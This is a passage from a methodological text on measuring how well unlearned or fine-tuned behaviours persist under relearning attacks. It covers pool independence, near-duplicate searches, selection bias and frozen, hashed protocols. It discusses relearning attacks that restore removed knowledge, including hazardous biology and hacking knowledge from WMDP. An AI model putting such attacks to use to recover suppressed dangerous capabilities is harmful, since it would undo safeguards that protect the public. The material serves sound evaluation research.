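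The choice of attack data can also change how durable a removal looks. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, tested JensUn, a method that trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the unwanted facts. After unlearning 100 facts about five historical events, the model could answer none of the questions. Retraining it on unrelated general knowledge raised accuracy on those facts to 3%, while retraining it on questions about related events, such as other space missions, raised accuracy to 23%. When the unlearning ran twice as long, accuracy was 3% after either attack.

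The two attacks differed in more than subject. Both ran for 600 steps, but the general-knowledge attack used 200 questions and the other used 400, so the model saw each general-knowledge question about twice as often. Glass and colleagues argue that training unrelated to a behaviour puts no pressure on it and so doesn't meaningfully test it, and they deliberately included some training examples that opposed their edits. A researcher who replaces a contaminated attack pool therefore has to check that the new one opposes the behaviour as strongly as the old one did.

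### Measuring the effect of reuse

To measure how much reusing training prompts matters, the researcher can run the two-copy experiment from the previous section, keeping the number of prompts, the kind of target response and the number of steps the same in both attacks. She scores both copies on the training prompts and on prompts that neither training nor the attacks used. This gives four persistence figures, each calculated from the base and before-attack rates on the same set of prompts.

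The table gives invented results, in per cent, for four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Reuse attack, untouched prompts | Reuse attack, training prompts | New-prompt attack, untouched prompts | New-prompt attack, training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse makes no difference elsewhere | 60 | 5 | 60 | 90 |
| Reuse removes more everywhere | 35 | 5 | 60 | 90 |
| Reuse teaches an exception | 85 | 5 | 60 | 90 |
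| The attacks are too strong to compare | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The most important comparison is between the two scores on untouched prompts. Compared with an attack that uses new prompts, reusing prompts makes the behaviour look 25 points more fragile in the second row and 25 points tougher in the third.

After the reuse attack, the score on the training prompts is 5% in each of the first three rows. A researcher who looked only at that score would conclude that the behaviour had almost gone in all three, even where 85% of it remained on other questions.

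After the new-prompt attack, the behaviour's persistence is 90% on prompts the model was trained on, compared with 60% on prompts it wasn't. The 90% is the contaminated value in the mixture formula when training prompts get into the evaluation pool. When attack prompts get in instead, the contaminated value is the same copy's score on its own attack prompts.

When all four scores are close to zero, as in the last row, she should compare the copies at an earlier point in the attack.

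A difference between the copies also has to be larger than the noise. If the two scores on 200 untouched prompts are 60% and 50%, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points when she treats them as unrelated samples. It falls to 3.5 points if she compares the copies prompt by prompt and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Without pairing, she would need nearly 400 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference (*evalci* automates this kind of calculation). More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs, so she still has to repeat both attacks with several seeds.

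### Scoring the questions the attacker supplied

Singh and colleagues also gave the attacker some of the unlearned facts, which shows how much an overlap between attack and evaluation can matter. After unlearning with JensUn, the model answered none of 20 questions about the Salem witch trials. They retrained it for 1,000 steps on 2, 5 or 10 of these questions and scored it on the rest.

They do not give a score for the supplied questions, but a model that trains for 1,000 steps on ten or fewer short answers will very probably learn them all. The third column of the table is calculated as if it did, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the held-out result.

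| Questions supplied | Held-out questions answered | Score on all 20, if the model learned every supplied answer | Range consistent with the held-out result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 18 | 10% | 0% to 19% |
| 5 | 1 of 15 | 30% | 0.2% to 32% |
| 10 | 1 of 10 | 55% | 0.3% to 45% |

On the held-out questions, the model never recovered more than one answer. Scoring it on all 20 questions would have made the removal look weak and the attack seem to get much stronger as the attacker obtained more facts, but almost all of that increase would have come from the model repeating answers it had just learned.

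Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of strong resistance, and the results fit that reading, but the samples are tiny. One correct answer out of ten is consistent with a true recovery rate of 45%. We also can't tell from the three results whether giving the attacker more questions helps, because the increase from 0% to 10% is a single answer. Pooling the results would add little, because they reuse the same few questions about one event.

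In a second test, they retrained the model on two of the five historical events and scored it on 60 held-out questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The last result is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 27%, which is firmer evidence that retraining did not recover most of the unlearned facts. Including the 40 questions supplied in retraining would have raised the figure to 49%, again assuming the model had learned them all.

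### A broken model can look resistant

Even when the question pools are disjoint, an attack that damages the whole model, as one of He and colleagues' methods did, may bring persistence close to zero without specifically removing the behaviour.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) show in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* that results can be misleading without a test of general abilities. They used several methods to unlearn hazardous biology and hacking knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, then gave each model the same relearning attack, which was five passes through 50 documents of the unlearned material. The attack raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by 27 percentage points for the model unlearned with RMU, and by at most 1.2 points for those unlearned with three other methods, including gradient ascent.

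Those three methods look far more durable because their models had collapsed and could relearn hardly anything from so small an attack. The three models answered between 24% and 27% of general knowledge questions correctly, about what guessing would give, compared with 66% for the original model. Three more methods also showed almost no recovery, but in their case there was nothing to recover because they had barely changed the model.

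An attack can also repair a damaged model. In Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent reduced general accuracy from 60% to 26%. The relearning attack brought it back to 55% and also raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by 17 points. Ataee and Triantafillou attribute that second rise to partial repair of the model rather than recovery of the targeted knowledge.

The same could happen in a persistence experiment if the original fine-tuning damaged the model. Counter-training on well-written responses might restore its fluency, allowing it to admit uncertainty in some cases where it had been too incoherent to do so. The measured persistence would then be too high, perhaps above 100%.

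A multiple-choice test of general knowledge, such as MMLU, may miss the damage. After GradDiff, the model that Singh and colleagues tested scored 57.5% on MMLU, compared with 59.6% originally. But when a judge model compared the two models' written responses, the GradDiff model's win rate was 0.22, where 0.5 would mean equal quality. It often repeated a single token. Multiple-choice scoring only checks which option the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can do well without being able to write a sentence. A researcher who scores written admissions of uncertainty should also test written responses to ordinary requests.

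She should also test whether the model can still answer questions close to the behaviour, such as when a well-known monastery was founded. In the TRIAGE experiments, RMU lowered Llama's general accuracy by only one point, to 65%. But on 100 questions about computer security, the RMU model got 58 right, compared with 82 for a model that another method had left almost unchanged.

This test also needs enough questions. On small random samples of related biology questions, RMU seemed to lower accuracy from 77.5% to 60%. On the full set of 310, the RMU model answered 188 correctly and the almost unchanged model 199, a difference of less than 4 percentage points.

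## Splitting questions so that the pools are independent

Removing shared prompts makes two pools disjoint but not necessarily independent. Pools are independent if learning the items in one doesn't help with the items in the other, beyond teaching the general behaviour under study. Two prompts with almost no words in common can still test the same fact, so a model that has learned the response to one has also learned something about the other. To prevent this, the researcher has to group related prompts before splitting them and keep each group in one pool.

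### One question in four wordings

Suppose a researcher writes 300 questions and, to get more data, has a language model reword each of them three times. She splits the resulting 1,200 prompts, no two of them identical, at random into three pools of 400. The table shows where the four wordings of a question about an invented monastery might end up under this split and under one that keeps them together.

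| Prompt | Random split by row | Split by group |
|---|---|---|
| When was Aldermere Priory founded? | Training | Attack |
| In which year did monks establish Aldermere Priory? | Attack | Attack |
| How old is Aldermere Priory? | Evaluation | Attack |
| Aldermere Priory dates from what year? | Evaluation | Attack |

If a researcher splits the questions by row, differently worded questions about the same fact can end up in all three pools. For example, she may train the model to hedge about a priory's date, train it in the attack to sound certain about that date, and then score it on the same date twice. A search for identical prompts won't find this overlap because the wording differs.

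Nearly every question ends up like this. Each of the other three wordings has a two-thirds chance of falling outside the attack pool, so all three do about 30% of the time. About 70% of her evaluation prompts will therefore have a rewording in the attack pool, and 96% will have one in either the attack or training pool. Suppose persistence is 60% on questions the attack did not cover and 20% on questions it covered in another wording. Ignoring the overlap with the training pool, she would report 32% persistence overall.

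### Grouping before splitting

The remedy is to split groups of related prompts instead of single prompts, in this order:

1. Collect more candidates than the experiment needs, and note each one's source, author and template.
2. Group the prompts that share a fact, a scenario, a template or a source.
3. Assign whole groups to the three pools at random.
4. Search for near-duplicates that have ended up in different pools.
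5. Read the closest pairs and decide whether learning one response would help with the other.

Step 2 takes judgement because groups can merge through shared questions. "Who was king when monks founded Aldermere Priory?" belongs with the four prompts above, since anyone who knows the date can work out the king. If it also belongs with every other question about that king, and those belong with questions about his wars, the group soon contains half the collection. Dropping the few prompts that link otherwise separate groups usually does less harm than keeping them.

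Grouping questions by template changes the split more than grouping them by fact. "When was Aldermere Priory founded?" and "When was Kelby Abbey founded?" concern different facts but use the same template, so grouping by template puts them in the same pool, along with every other founding-date question. Whether a researcher should group by template depends on what she wants to claim.

If step 5 turns up a near-duplicate pair, she should either merge the two groups and repeat the random assignment, or delete one of the prompts. Moving prompts between pools by hand would let her expectations affect the split. She has to finish this before training starts, and should include the final assignment in the experiment's dated record.

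With only a few groups, random assignment can produce uneven pools. If a researcher splits twelve templates into three pools of four, one pool may get most of the hard questions. She can reduce this risk by randomly assigning templates within each topic, so that every pool covers the same topics, and by repeating the experiment with a second random assignment.

### Testing on facts that the attacker could not guess

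Deeb and Roger needed independent pools because they wanted to know whether unlearning removes a fact or merely hides it. Their formal definition of removal concerns a single question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights of the trained model, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer completely if

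I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells you about another. If it is zero, the unlearned weights contain no trace of which year was correct.

Nobody can calculate this for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a relearning attack. They retrain the unlearned model on some of the facts (T) and test it on the others (V). If the model can answer questions about V again, and nothing in T could have taught it the answers, it must have kept them through unlearning. This inference works only if the facts are independent. Deeb and Roger set a strict standard for independence, under which someone who knew every fact but one, as well as the rest of the training data, should still have no realistic way to guess the last.

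They used four datasets that met this standard in different ways:

- The first consisted of twentieth-century events and their years, such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975.
- For the second, they sorted the 58 subjects of the MMLU test into ten broad categories with little in common and assigned whole categories. Four went into T, one went into V, and the other five served to check that the model kept its remaining knowledge.
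- The third was a thinned-out version of WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology and hacking.
- The fourth was the set of random names and birth years.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU, and training on sentences that state a wrong answer. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences, then retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. Each retraining used 628 questions, with 157 held out. They calculated the recovery rate by dividing the retrained model's accuracy by that of the original model after the same retraining, so practice with the multiple-choice format alone could not produce a high rate.

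For knowledge from pretraining, the original large-scale training on text, every recovery rate was above 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. These rates include the MMLU test, where the attack and evaluation questions came from different subjects. The attack therefore restored knowledge well beyond the subjects it covered, and facts shared between the two sets of questions are unlikely to explain the recovery.

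Retraining on T might not bring back V if the model hides each fact separately. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a model. They trained birthdays into the first half of its layers, froze that half, and then used only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays while training the model to keep other birthdays. Accuracy dropped to 32% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 72% on the others. Retraining on T brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 92%. They still expect the test to fail if a model hides different facts in quite separate places, so a low score on V doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

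They also chose the learning rate and the number of passes that gave the highest accuracy on V. This makes sense when the aim is to find the strongest attack, but the best of many tries scores high partly by chance. A researcher who wants an unbiased persistence figure should tune the attack on a small fourth pool, also separated by group, and use the evaluation pool only after the settings are final.

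### The duplicated birthdays

The random birthdays should have been the safest of the four datasets, since one invented person's birth year can't be inferred from another's. But in an earlier version of the paper, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information after unlearning. After an ICLR reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates with new people. Retraining could then no longer recover most of the information that GradDiff or training on wrong answers had removed.

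The correction reversed the conclusion for those two methods, but not for RMU. Retraining after RMU still recovers much of the information. Deeb and Roger's historical note doesn't give the number of duplicates or the old accuracies, so readers can't calculate the size of the error.

They also don't explain how the duplicates caused it. The model could not simply have learned V's answers from the duplicates in T. If Aidan Li appeared in T with the year 1965 and in V with 1994, retraining would have taught the model the wrong answer for V. A few names also could not have directly changed the total much. If ten of the 157 held-out questions had duplicate names, getting all ten right instead of wrong would have raised accuracy by only six points. Either there were more duplicates than "a few" suggests, or they changed how the model stored or unlearned the whole dataset.

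The mixture formula for partial overlap would not have predicted this, because it assumes that a shared item affects only its own score. That assumption is reasonable when the evaluation pool overlaps with one other pool and the prompts are otherwise independent. Here the duplicates were also in the data that Deeb and Roger used to install and unlearn the facts. Dropping the affected questions afterwards might not have corrected the result, so they were right to repair the dataset and rerun the experiment.

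A simple search for repeated questions could have found the fault, because both entries for Aidan Li would contain "When was Aidan Li born?" A search for repeated rows would miss it, because each row includes the answer and the years differ. The researcher should therefore search for repeated prompts, repeated answers and repeated names separately.

### Invented authors

TOFU is a widely used unlearning benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. A model can't have read about these authors, and learning about one shouldn't help it answer questions about another. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before the benchmark existed. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions for each author, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the 2,000 questions, and tested it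 on held-out questions. Its accuracy on these rose significantly.

Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations, patterns that let a model answer a question without knowing the relevant fact. A relearning attack on TOFU could then raise accuracy on unlearned questions by teaching the model these patterns, even if the unlearning had been perfect.

They treat the questions as being about distinct people. Each author has ten questions, so that is true only if each author's questions stayed together, and they don't describe a split by author. If they drew the questions at random, many held-out questions would have been about authors from the training set. For any held-out question, the chance that at least one of the other nine about the same author was in training would be 37% with 100 training questions, 61% with 200 and 92% with 500. A model that has learned where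 an author was born could better guess the language she writes in. The experiment is good evidence that disjoint questions can be dependent, but weaker evidence that questions about different authors are.

Information could still pass between the pools through patterns that the questions share. If the correct option in a set of multiple-choice questions tended to be the longest, a model could learn this from any hundred of the questions and use it on all the others. The same could happen with biographies of invented authors if, say, most of them had won a prize. Comparing questions in pairs would not reveal the problem, because no two of them need look alike.

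Fine-tuning may also have taught Phi-1.5 how to answer multiple-choice questions in general. To separate this effect from that of patterns in TOFU, one could fine-tune another copy on questions about another subject, such as chemistry, in the same format and compare the two gains.

### Attacking a model that never learned the material

Both groups of researchers ran a control in which they took a model that had never learned or unlearned any of the questions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the others. Feng and colleagues found that their model improved on the other TOFU questions. Deeb and Roger's model, tested on birthdays, scored 31.2% in the best of their attempts, against 25% for guessing. The excess may be due to chance, since this was their best attempt and the standard error of a guessing model's score on 157 questions is 3.5 points.

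Any improvement in this control comes from the attack data, not from hidden knowledge. If retraining raises the unlearned model from 25% to 60% and a never-trained model from 25% to 40%, the attack data can explain at least part of the unlearned model's gain. If the never-trained model also reaches 60%, the unlearned model's gain is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

The control is seldom possible for knowledge from pretraining, because someone would have to pretrain another model without that knowledge. A very small attack is a partial substitute, since it can't teach much. Feng and colleagues cite work by Łucki and colleagues, who used RMU to unlearn WMDP's biology questions, lowering accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from outside the unlearned set then raised it to 62.4%. Five examples can hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions, though they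 could have taught it a format.

In a persistence experiment, the researcher already has the never-trained model, because she started from it. She counter-trains a copy of it with the same attack pool and scores it on the same evaluation pool. In the original example, the rate was 10% before training, 80% after training and 45% after the attack, so persistence was 50%. If the attack also lowers the untrained model's rate from 10% to 4%, the gap between the two attacked models is 41 points, compared with 70 before the attack. By this measure, 59% of the difference remains.

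This comparison is limited because the untrained model's rate can fall by only ten points, even if the attack makes the model much more confident about the evaluation questions. The researcher should therefore also check whether the attack has taught the untrained model any facts covered by those questions.

For example, an attack response might state with complete confidence that monks founded Aldermere Priory in 1132. If an evaluation prompt then asks how sure the model is of the priory's date, a confident response may be reasonable, because the attack has just supplied the date. The model would score as less candid only because it had learned the date. To detect this, the researcher can ask the untrained model the factual questions behind the evaluation pool before and after the attack. If its accuracy rises clearly, the pools share facts or patterns, and she should find and separate them.

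But the control would probably not have exposed the duplicated birthdays, because a never-trained model that learned 1965 for Aidan Li would have done no better on a question whose answer was 1994. The control detects data that teaches the model answers to the evaluation questions, but not faults that change how the model learns or unlearns those answers, so the researcher also needs to search the prompts.

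### Looking for near-duplicates

The easiest search is for exact matches, after removing differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. It finds copying errors and repeated names, but misses questions that differ by even one word.

An n-gram search looks for runs of n consecutive words that two prompts share. Long runs are a good sign that one text was copied from the other, but they are of little use for short questions. Consider three of the prompts used above:

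- When was Aldermere Priory founded?
- In which year did monks establish Aldermere Priory?
- When was Kelby Abbey founded?

The first two questions ask for the same fact but share only two words, while the first and third ask for different facts and share three. Counting shared words therefore ranks the first and third as closer, even though it is splitting the first two across pools that would make the pools dependent. The longest run of shared words is two for both pairs, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

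Embeddings handle rewording better. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researcher can compute the similarity between every evaluation prompt and its nearest neighbour in each of the other pools, then sort the results.

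Deeb and Roger used this method to filter WMDP. They first used a keyword search to remove skill-based questions, such as those asking for a program's output. They then compared questions with questions and answers with answers, and excluded items whose similarity was above 0.7 for hacking or 0.6 for biology. Finally, they read pairs just below those thresholds to check that they didn't seem to concern the same facts. This left 785 of the 3,260 questions.

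One of the pairs they found asked about the same file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, in identical words. In another, one question asked what is required to set up a component of a hacking tool, and the other asked for the first step in setting it up. But they say that most of the questions the method excluded were not really duplicates. That loss is acceptable for a benchmark with thousands of questions. A researcher with 300 groups would have too few left if she lost three quarters of them, so she should use a similarity threshold to choose which pairs to read instead of deleting everything above it.

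Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, compared new evaluation prompts with their training data. They had trained a model to follow an Islamic ethical framework, using 2,546 distinct prompts from three teams of experts. Each team's leader wrote 50 evaluation prompts after the teams had finished. The embedding model they used gives most pairs of texts a high similarity, so they first subtracted the average embedding of the training set. After this, random pairs of training prompts had a median similarity of about 0.

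The median similarity between an evaluation prompt and its nearest training prompt was 0.45, compared with 0.50 between a training prompt and its nearest neighbour among the other training prompts. The researchers conclude that the evaluation set consists largely of new questions on topics the training data already covered.

The worst cases have little effect on a median. No evaluation prompt was identical to a training prompt, but human readers judged that six of the 150 closely rephrased one. The model trained on the new data won 51.3% of its 450 comparisons with the baseline model, and the six prompts accounted for 18 of those comparisons. Sencar and colleagues calculated that even if the new model had won all 18, excluding them would have lowered its win rate by only two points. This is a good way to report leftover near-duplicates, but it works only because the six prompts were in the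 evaluation set and could be dropped. The same calculation would not cover near-duplicates between a training pool and an attack pool.

The comparison with the training data can also mislead. One team had written the same questions in several forms, which raised the median similarity among its own training prompts to 0.72. Its evaluation prompts, at 0.48, were no further from the training data than the other teams' were, but they looked more distant next to the inflated figure. A researcher should remove such duplicates from the training pool before using it as a baseline.

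Similarity scores don't directly measure dependence. Two founding-date questions about different monasteries will score high, although neither answer helps with the other. The questions about the king and the priory's date, where one answer does help with the other, may well score lower. Thresholds also don't transfer between embedding models, so 0.45 in one study can't be compared with 0.6 in the other.

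People can judge whether one answer gives away another, but with 400 prompts in each pool, there are 160,000 pairs between any two pools, too many to read. If they read only the three nearest neighbours of each evaluation prompt in each of the other pools, there are 2,400 pairs, which two people could get through in a few days. They should do this before any model has been scored, so that a surprising result can't affect which pairs they call duplicates. Even careful readers will overlook patterns spread over the whole collection, such as the correct option being the longest, so the researcher needs the never-trained control for those.

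| Check | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Copies and repeated names | Any rewording |
| N-gram overlap | Copied passages and shared templates | Short questions in new words |
| Embedding similarity | Rewordings and shared topics | Different questions that depend on one fact |
| Human reading | Answers that give each other away | Pairs nobody reads and patterns across the whole set |
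| Attack on a never-trained model | Anything in the attack data that teaches the evaluation answers | Faults that affect only installation or removal |

Published papers often summarise these checks in a sentence. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, trained models to refuse whenever they internally recognise a request as harmful. They report in the main text that they verified that the evaluation prompts do not overlap with the two training corpora, and they put the contamination analysis in an appendix. A reader can conclude from this that the pools are disjoint, but not that they are independent, because two requests for the same dangerous instructions can be worded differently, and "overlap" may or may not cover such pairs.

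A complete check also covers prompts that researchers use for purposes other than ordinary training. Chua and colleagues used 300 harmful prompts from another collection, AdvBench, to locate the patterns of internal activity that their method trains on. Those prompts also influence the final model, so they should be separate from the evaluation pool.

### How far apart the pools should be

Making the pools as different as possible isn't always best, because the distance between the training and evaluation pools determines how general a behaviour the researcher can claim to have installed. In the table, she has trained the model on monasteries' founding dates.

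| New in the evaluation pool | Example | Claim that a high score before the attack supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | How old is Aldermere Priory? | The model hedges on trained questions when someone rephrases them |
| Facts, with the same template | When was Kelby Abbey founded? | It hedges on founding dates of monasteries |
| Topics, with the same writers | How many people still speak Livonian? | It hedges on other obscure facts, when the researchers ask |
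| Topics and source | Questions that customers have sent in | It hedges on questions that the researchers did not shape |

The first kind of split can't rule out memorisation, because the model has seen a response to every question in some form. It is useful as an extra test but shouldn't be the main evaluation.

Many benchmarks use a split of the second kind. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built questions to test whether a model can be made to express 72 concepts, such as autonomy or enthusiasm. For each concept, an automated pipeline writes the questions and divides them into 70 for training, 30 for testing and 5 for validation. The pipeline also rewrites each question towards a related but different concept, so that the wording doesn't prompt the model to express the target concept. Because the same pipeline writes the training and test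 questions, the results support claims about new questions from that pipeline. A method that does well might have learned something about how the pipeline phrases questions, and only questions from another source would reveal this.

Questions written by the same people tend to be similar. Among the training prompts that Sencar and colleagues collected, on average 80% of a prompt's ten nearest neighbours came from the same team, compared with 39% if the teams had been mixed at random. The teams emphasised different topics, which explains at least some of this clustering. The team leaders also wrote the evaluation prompts, so the results support a claim about new questions from the same experts, which is narrower than a claim about questions from the public. An important difference between the two sets is that the teams kept a training prompt only if at least one existing model answered it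 unacceptably, whereas the evaluation prompts were not filtered this way.

The distance between the attack and evaluation pools affects a separate claim, about how far the removal spreads. It can change the persistence figure a lot even if the pools share no facts. Suppose the linear example also has a feature for each prompt's topic, as strong as the feature that all prompts share. We train the model on ten prompts about monasteries and ten about chemistry, then attack it with twenty new prompts about monasteries. Persistence is 20% on fresh monastery questions and 60% on fresh chemistry questions. If the attack covers both topics equally, persistence is 25% on both.

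All of these figures are correct. The 20% measures what happens when a company's customers retrain the model on the topic they go on to ask about, and the 60% measures what happens to the model's behaviour on other topics. The researcher should report them separately, because the weighting in an average would depend only on how many questions of each kind she happened to include.

Question pools can also differ in format. Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually needs fewer samples when the retraining data has the same format as the unlearning data, for example when both are multiple-choice questions instead of running text. Results also depend on how answers are scored. After relearning attacks on WMDP's biology questions, models recovered their original accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when they compared the probabilities of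 the full answers, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. If a researcher attacks and evaluates only with multiple-choice questions, the result may not hold for written responses.

Distant evaluation pools also need more questions. If training raises the rate of admitted uncertainty from 10% to 80% on founding dates but only from 10% to 30% on unrelated topics, a two-point error in the rate measured after the attack changes persistence by about 3 points in the first case and 10 in the second. In the linear example, a topic that is equally far from the training and attack pools has the same persistence as a nearer one, because the scores before and after the attack shrink in the same proportion. A real difference in persistence between near and far questions is therefore informative, but detecting it requires enough far questions.

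## Freezing the pools before training begins

Even when the training, attack and evaluation pools share no facts, the measured persistence can be wrong if the researcher chooses the questions after learning how the model responds to them.

Suppose a researcher has fine-tuned a model to admit uncertainty and wants evaluation prompts that bring out this behaviour. She writes 200 candidates, puts each to the model once, and keeps the ones where it admits uncertainty. If the model does so half the time on every candidate, she keeps about 100. Her measured rate before the attack is then 100% on those prompts, because she dropped every prompt where the model didn't admit uncertainty.

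She then runs an attack that has no effect and asks the 100 prompts again. The model admits uncertainty on about 50 of them, as it would have without the attack. If the untrained model never shows the behaviour, persistence is (50 − 0) / (100 − 0), or 50%. She reports that half of the behaviour has gone, although the attack removed none of it.

This is regression to the mean. The 100 prompts got into the pool partly by luck, and the luck doesn't repeat. How much the score falls depends on how random the responses are. A prompt that shows the behaviour with probability p gets into the pool with probability p, and then shows the behaviour again with probability p. The expected rate the second time is therefore

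E[p²] / E[p]

where E is the average over all the candidates. If every p is one half, this gives 50%. If the candidates' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it gives 67%. If the model always admits uncertainty on some prompts and never on the others, it gives 100%, and the selection causes no false loss.

She can remove the error by asking the chosen prompts a second time before the attack and using only the new responses. In the example, both measurements are then about 50%, and persistence is 100%. But if the fine-tuning really did work better on some prompts than on others, her pool still contains too many of the prompts where it worked best, so the result may not hold for other prompts. She can also check her setup by scoring the fine-tuned model twice with no attack in between. If persistence calculated from those two scores is well below 100%, something is wrong with the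 pool or the scoring.

### Other late choices

The table uses the earlier example of a model that admits uncertainty in 10% of its responses before training, 80% after training and 45% after the attack, for a persistence of 50%. It shows what the researcher would report if she made various choices after seeing the results. It assumes 200 evaluation prompts, each with the same chance of eliciting the behaviour. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and the judge is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as an admission.

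| Late choice | Reported persistence |
|---|---|
| Drop the prompts on which the fine-tuned model sounded certain | 39% |
| Drop the prompts on which the untrained model admitted uncertainty | 56% |
| Drop 20 prompts on which the attacked model sounded certain | 57% |
| Switch to a judge that misses a fifth of admissions, for the attacked model only | 37% |
| Switch to a judge that counts a fifth of confident responses as admissions, for the attacked model only | 66% |
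| Keep the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints from the installation | 47% |
| Keep the lowest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints from the attack | 42% |

Dropping questions after seeing a model's answers can bias the measured persistence in either direction. The behaviour looks more fragile if a researcher drops questions where the model failed to show it after installation, and more robust if the dropped questions are ones where it failed after the attack. The researcher may have a sensible reason for each deletion, since almost any question looks ambiguous to someone searching for ambiguity.

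The checkpoint figures assume that the ten checkpoints' scoring errors are independent. Checkpoints scored on the same prompts share some of their error, so the real bias would usually be smaller, but in the same direction. Choosing the best installation favours errors that raise the before-rate, and choosing the most successful attack favours errors that lower the after-rate, so both make measured persistence too low.

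Even frequent mistakes by the judge don't bias persistence if their rates stay the same throughout. If a judge catches a share t of the real admissions and wrongly counts a share f of the other responses, a true rate r becomes f + (t − f)r. Both differences in the persistence formula are multiplied by t − f, which cancels. Switching to a better judge halfway through is therefore worse than keeping a mediocre one. A researcher who has to change the judge should rescore all three models with the new one. Even then, trying several judges and keeping the result she likes best biases the figure toward what she hoped to find.

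Writing the attack prompts after seeing the model's weaknesses lowers the measured persistence. Suppose a researcher notices that the fine-tuned model often fails to hedge about dates, and fills the attack pool with questions about dates. The result is a fair measure of how the behaviour holds up against an attacker who studies the model first, but not of how it holds up against ordinary retraining. If she is comparing two training methods and tailors the attack to only one of them, the comparison is no longer valid. And if she noticed the weakness in the evaluation responses, information has passed from the evaluation pool to the attack pool, even if the two pools share no questions.

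### A separate development set

The experimenter has to look at some responses to set up the experiment. She needs to find a learning rate that installs the behaviour, decide how long the attack should run and check that the judge follows its instructions. She can do all of this with the small fourth pool for tuning the attack. Researchers call this a development set, and she can look at it as often as she likes, as long as she doesn't report its scores as the result.

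*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) shows how much such scores can worsen on new questions. The experiments use Ouro-1.4B, a small language model that runs the same layers up to four times on each question, and compare ways of stopping early to save computation. One selection rule chose the setting that saved the most computation while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy on the development questions. On new questions, five of the six settings chosen for the two main methods lost more than one point. In the worst case, the loss rose from 0.98 points to 1.57.

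A stricter rule also required the upper confidence bound on the loss to stay within one point. All nine settings reported under this rule lost less than a point on the new questions, but four had upper bounds above one point. Pagadala can't say how much of this came from small samples, from choosing and judging settings on the same data, or from differences between the old and new questions.

### The protocol in order

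1. Write the questions, group them, and split the groups into training, attack, evaluation and development pools.
2. Fix the scoring rule and the exclusions. This covers the exact version of the judge and its instructions, the number of responses per prompt, what to do with empty or unclear responses, and how to choose a checkpoint from development scores.
3. Save a manifest, which is a list of all the files with a cryptographic hash of each.
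4. Publish the manifest somewhere that records the date independently.
5. Train the behaviour into the model.
6. Attack it.
7. Open the evaluation results once.

The last step needs care because persistence depends on three measurements, two of which come before the attack. The researcher can give the evaluation prompts to the untrained, fine-tuned and attacked models, store the responses without reading them, and score them all together at the end. If she wants to know before the attack whether the installation worked, she can use the development set.

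Some settings can't go into the first record because the researcher has to train a model to find them. She can write down in advance how she will choose them, then add a second dated entry with her choices before she opens the results.

The manifest should include the scoring scripts as well as the questions. For *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), four studies built around a language model tuned on longevity, the researchers recorded a hash of every script when they froze the plan. Their analysis stops if any script has changed since then.

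### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, the usual kind, is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. Changing one comma in a list of 400 questions gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

If the hash of a file matches the hash in the manifest, the file is therefore the one the researcher hashed, down to the last character. Anyone with the file can check this in seconds. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gives readers the procedure, which is to fetch the labelled version from the project's public history and compute the hash again. A researcher can also publish the hash while keeping the questions secret, since nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the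 file. (A very short file is an exception, because someone could guess its contents and test each guess.)

A hash doesn't show when a researcher made the file. To show that, she needs a date from someone else, such as a public registry. Git, which most researchers use to keep the history of their code, takes the date of each saved version from the author's own computer, so the date is only as trustworthy as the author. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) acknowledges that its freeze time of 15:50 is the author's own statement. A note in the plan gives 15:46 and the first log after the freeze gives 15:51, which makes the time plausible, but these are also the author's records.

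A hash also does not show what the researcher had already seen. In the same study, the author had used the test cases to reproduce a published result before freezing the plan. One clause of the plan allowed this because the reproduction involved no fitting, but a stricter rule did not allow it. The paper discloses this conflict and lists every later use of the test cases.

A researcher could freeze ten plans and publish only the one that worked. A public list of all her plans makes this harder. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) includes such a list, with an experiment that found nothing and another that the researchers registered but did not run.

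### Three studies with sealed tests

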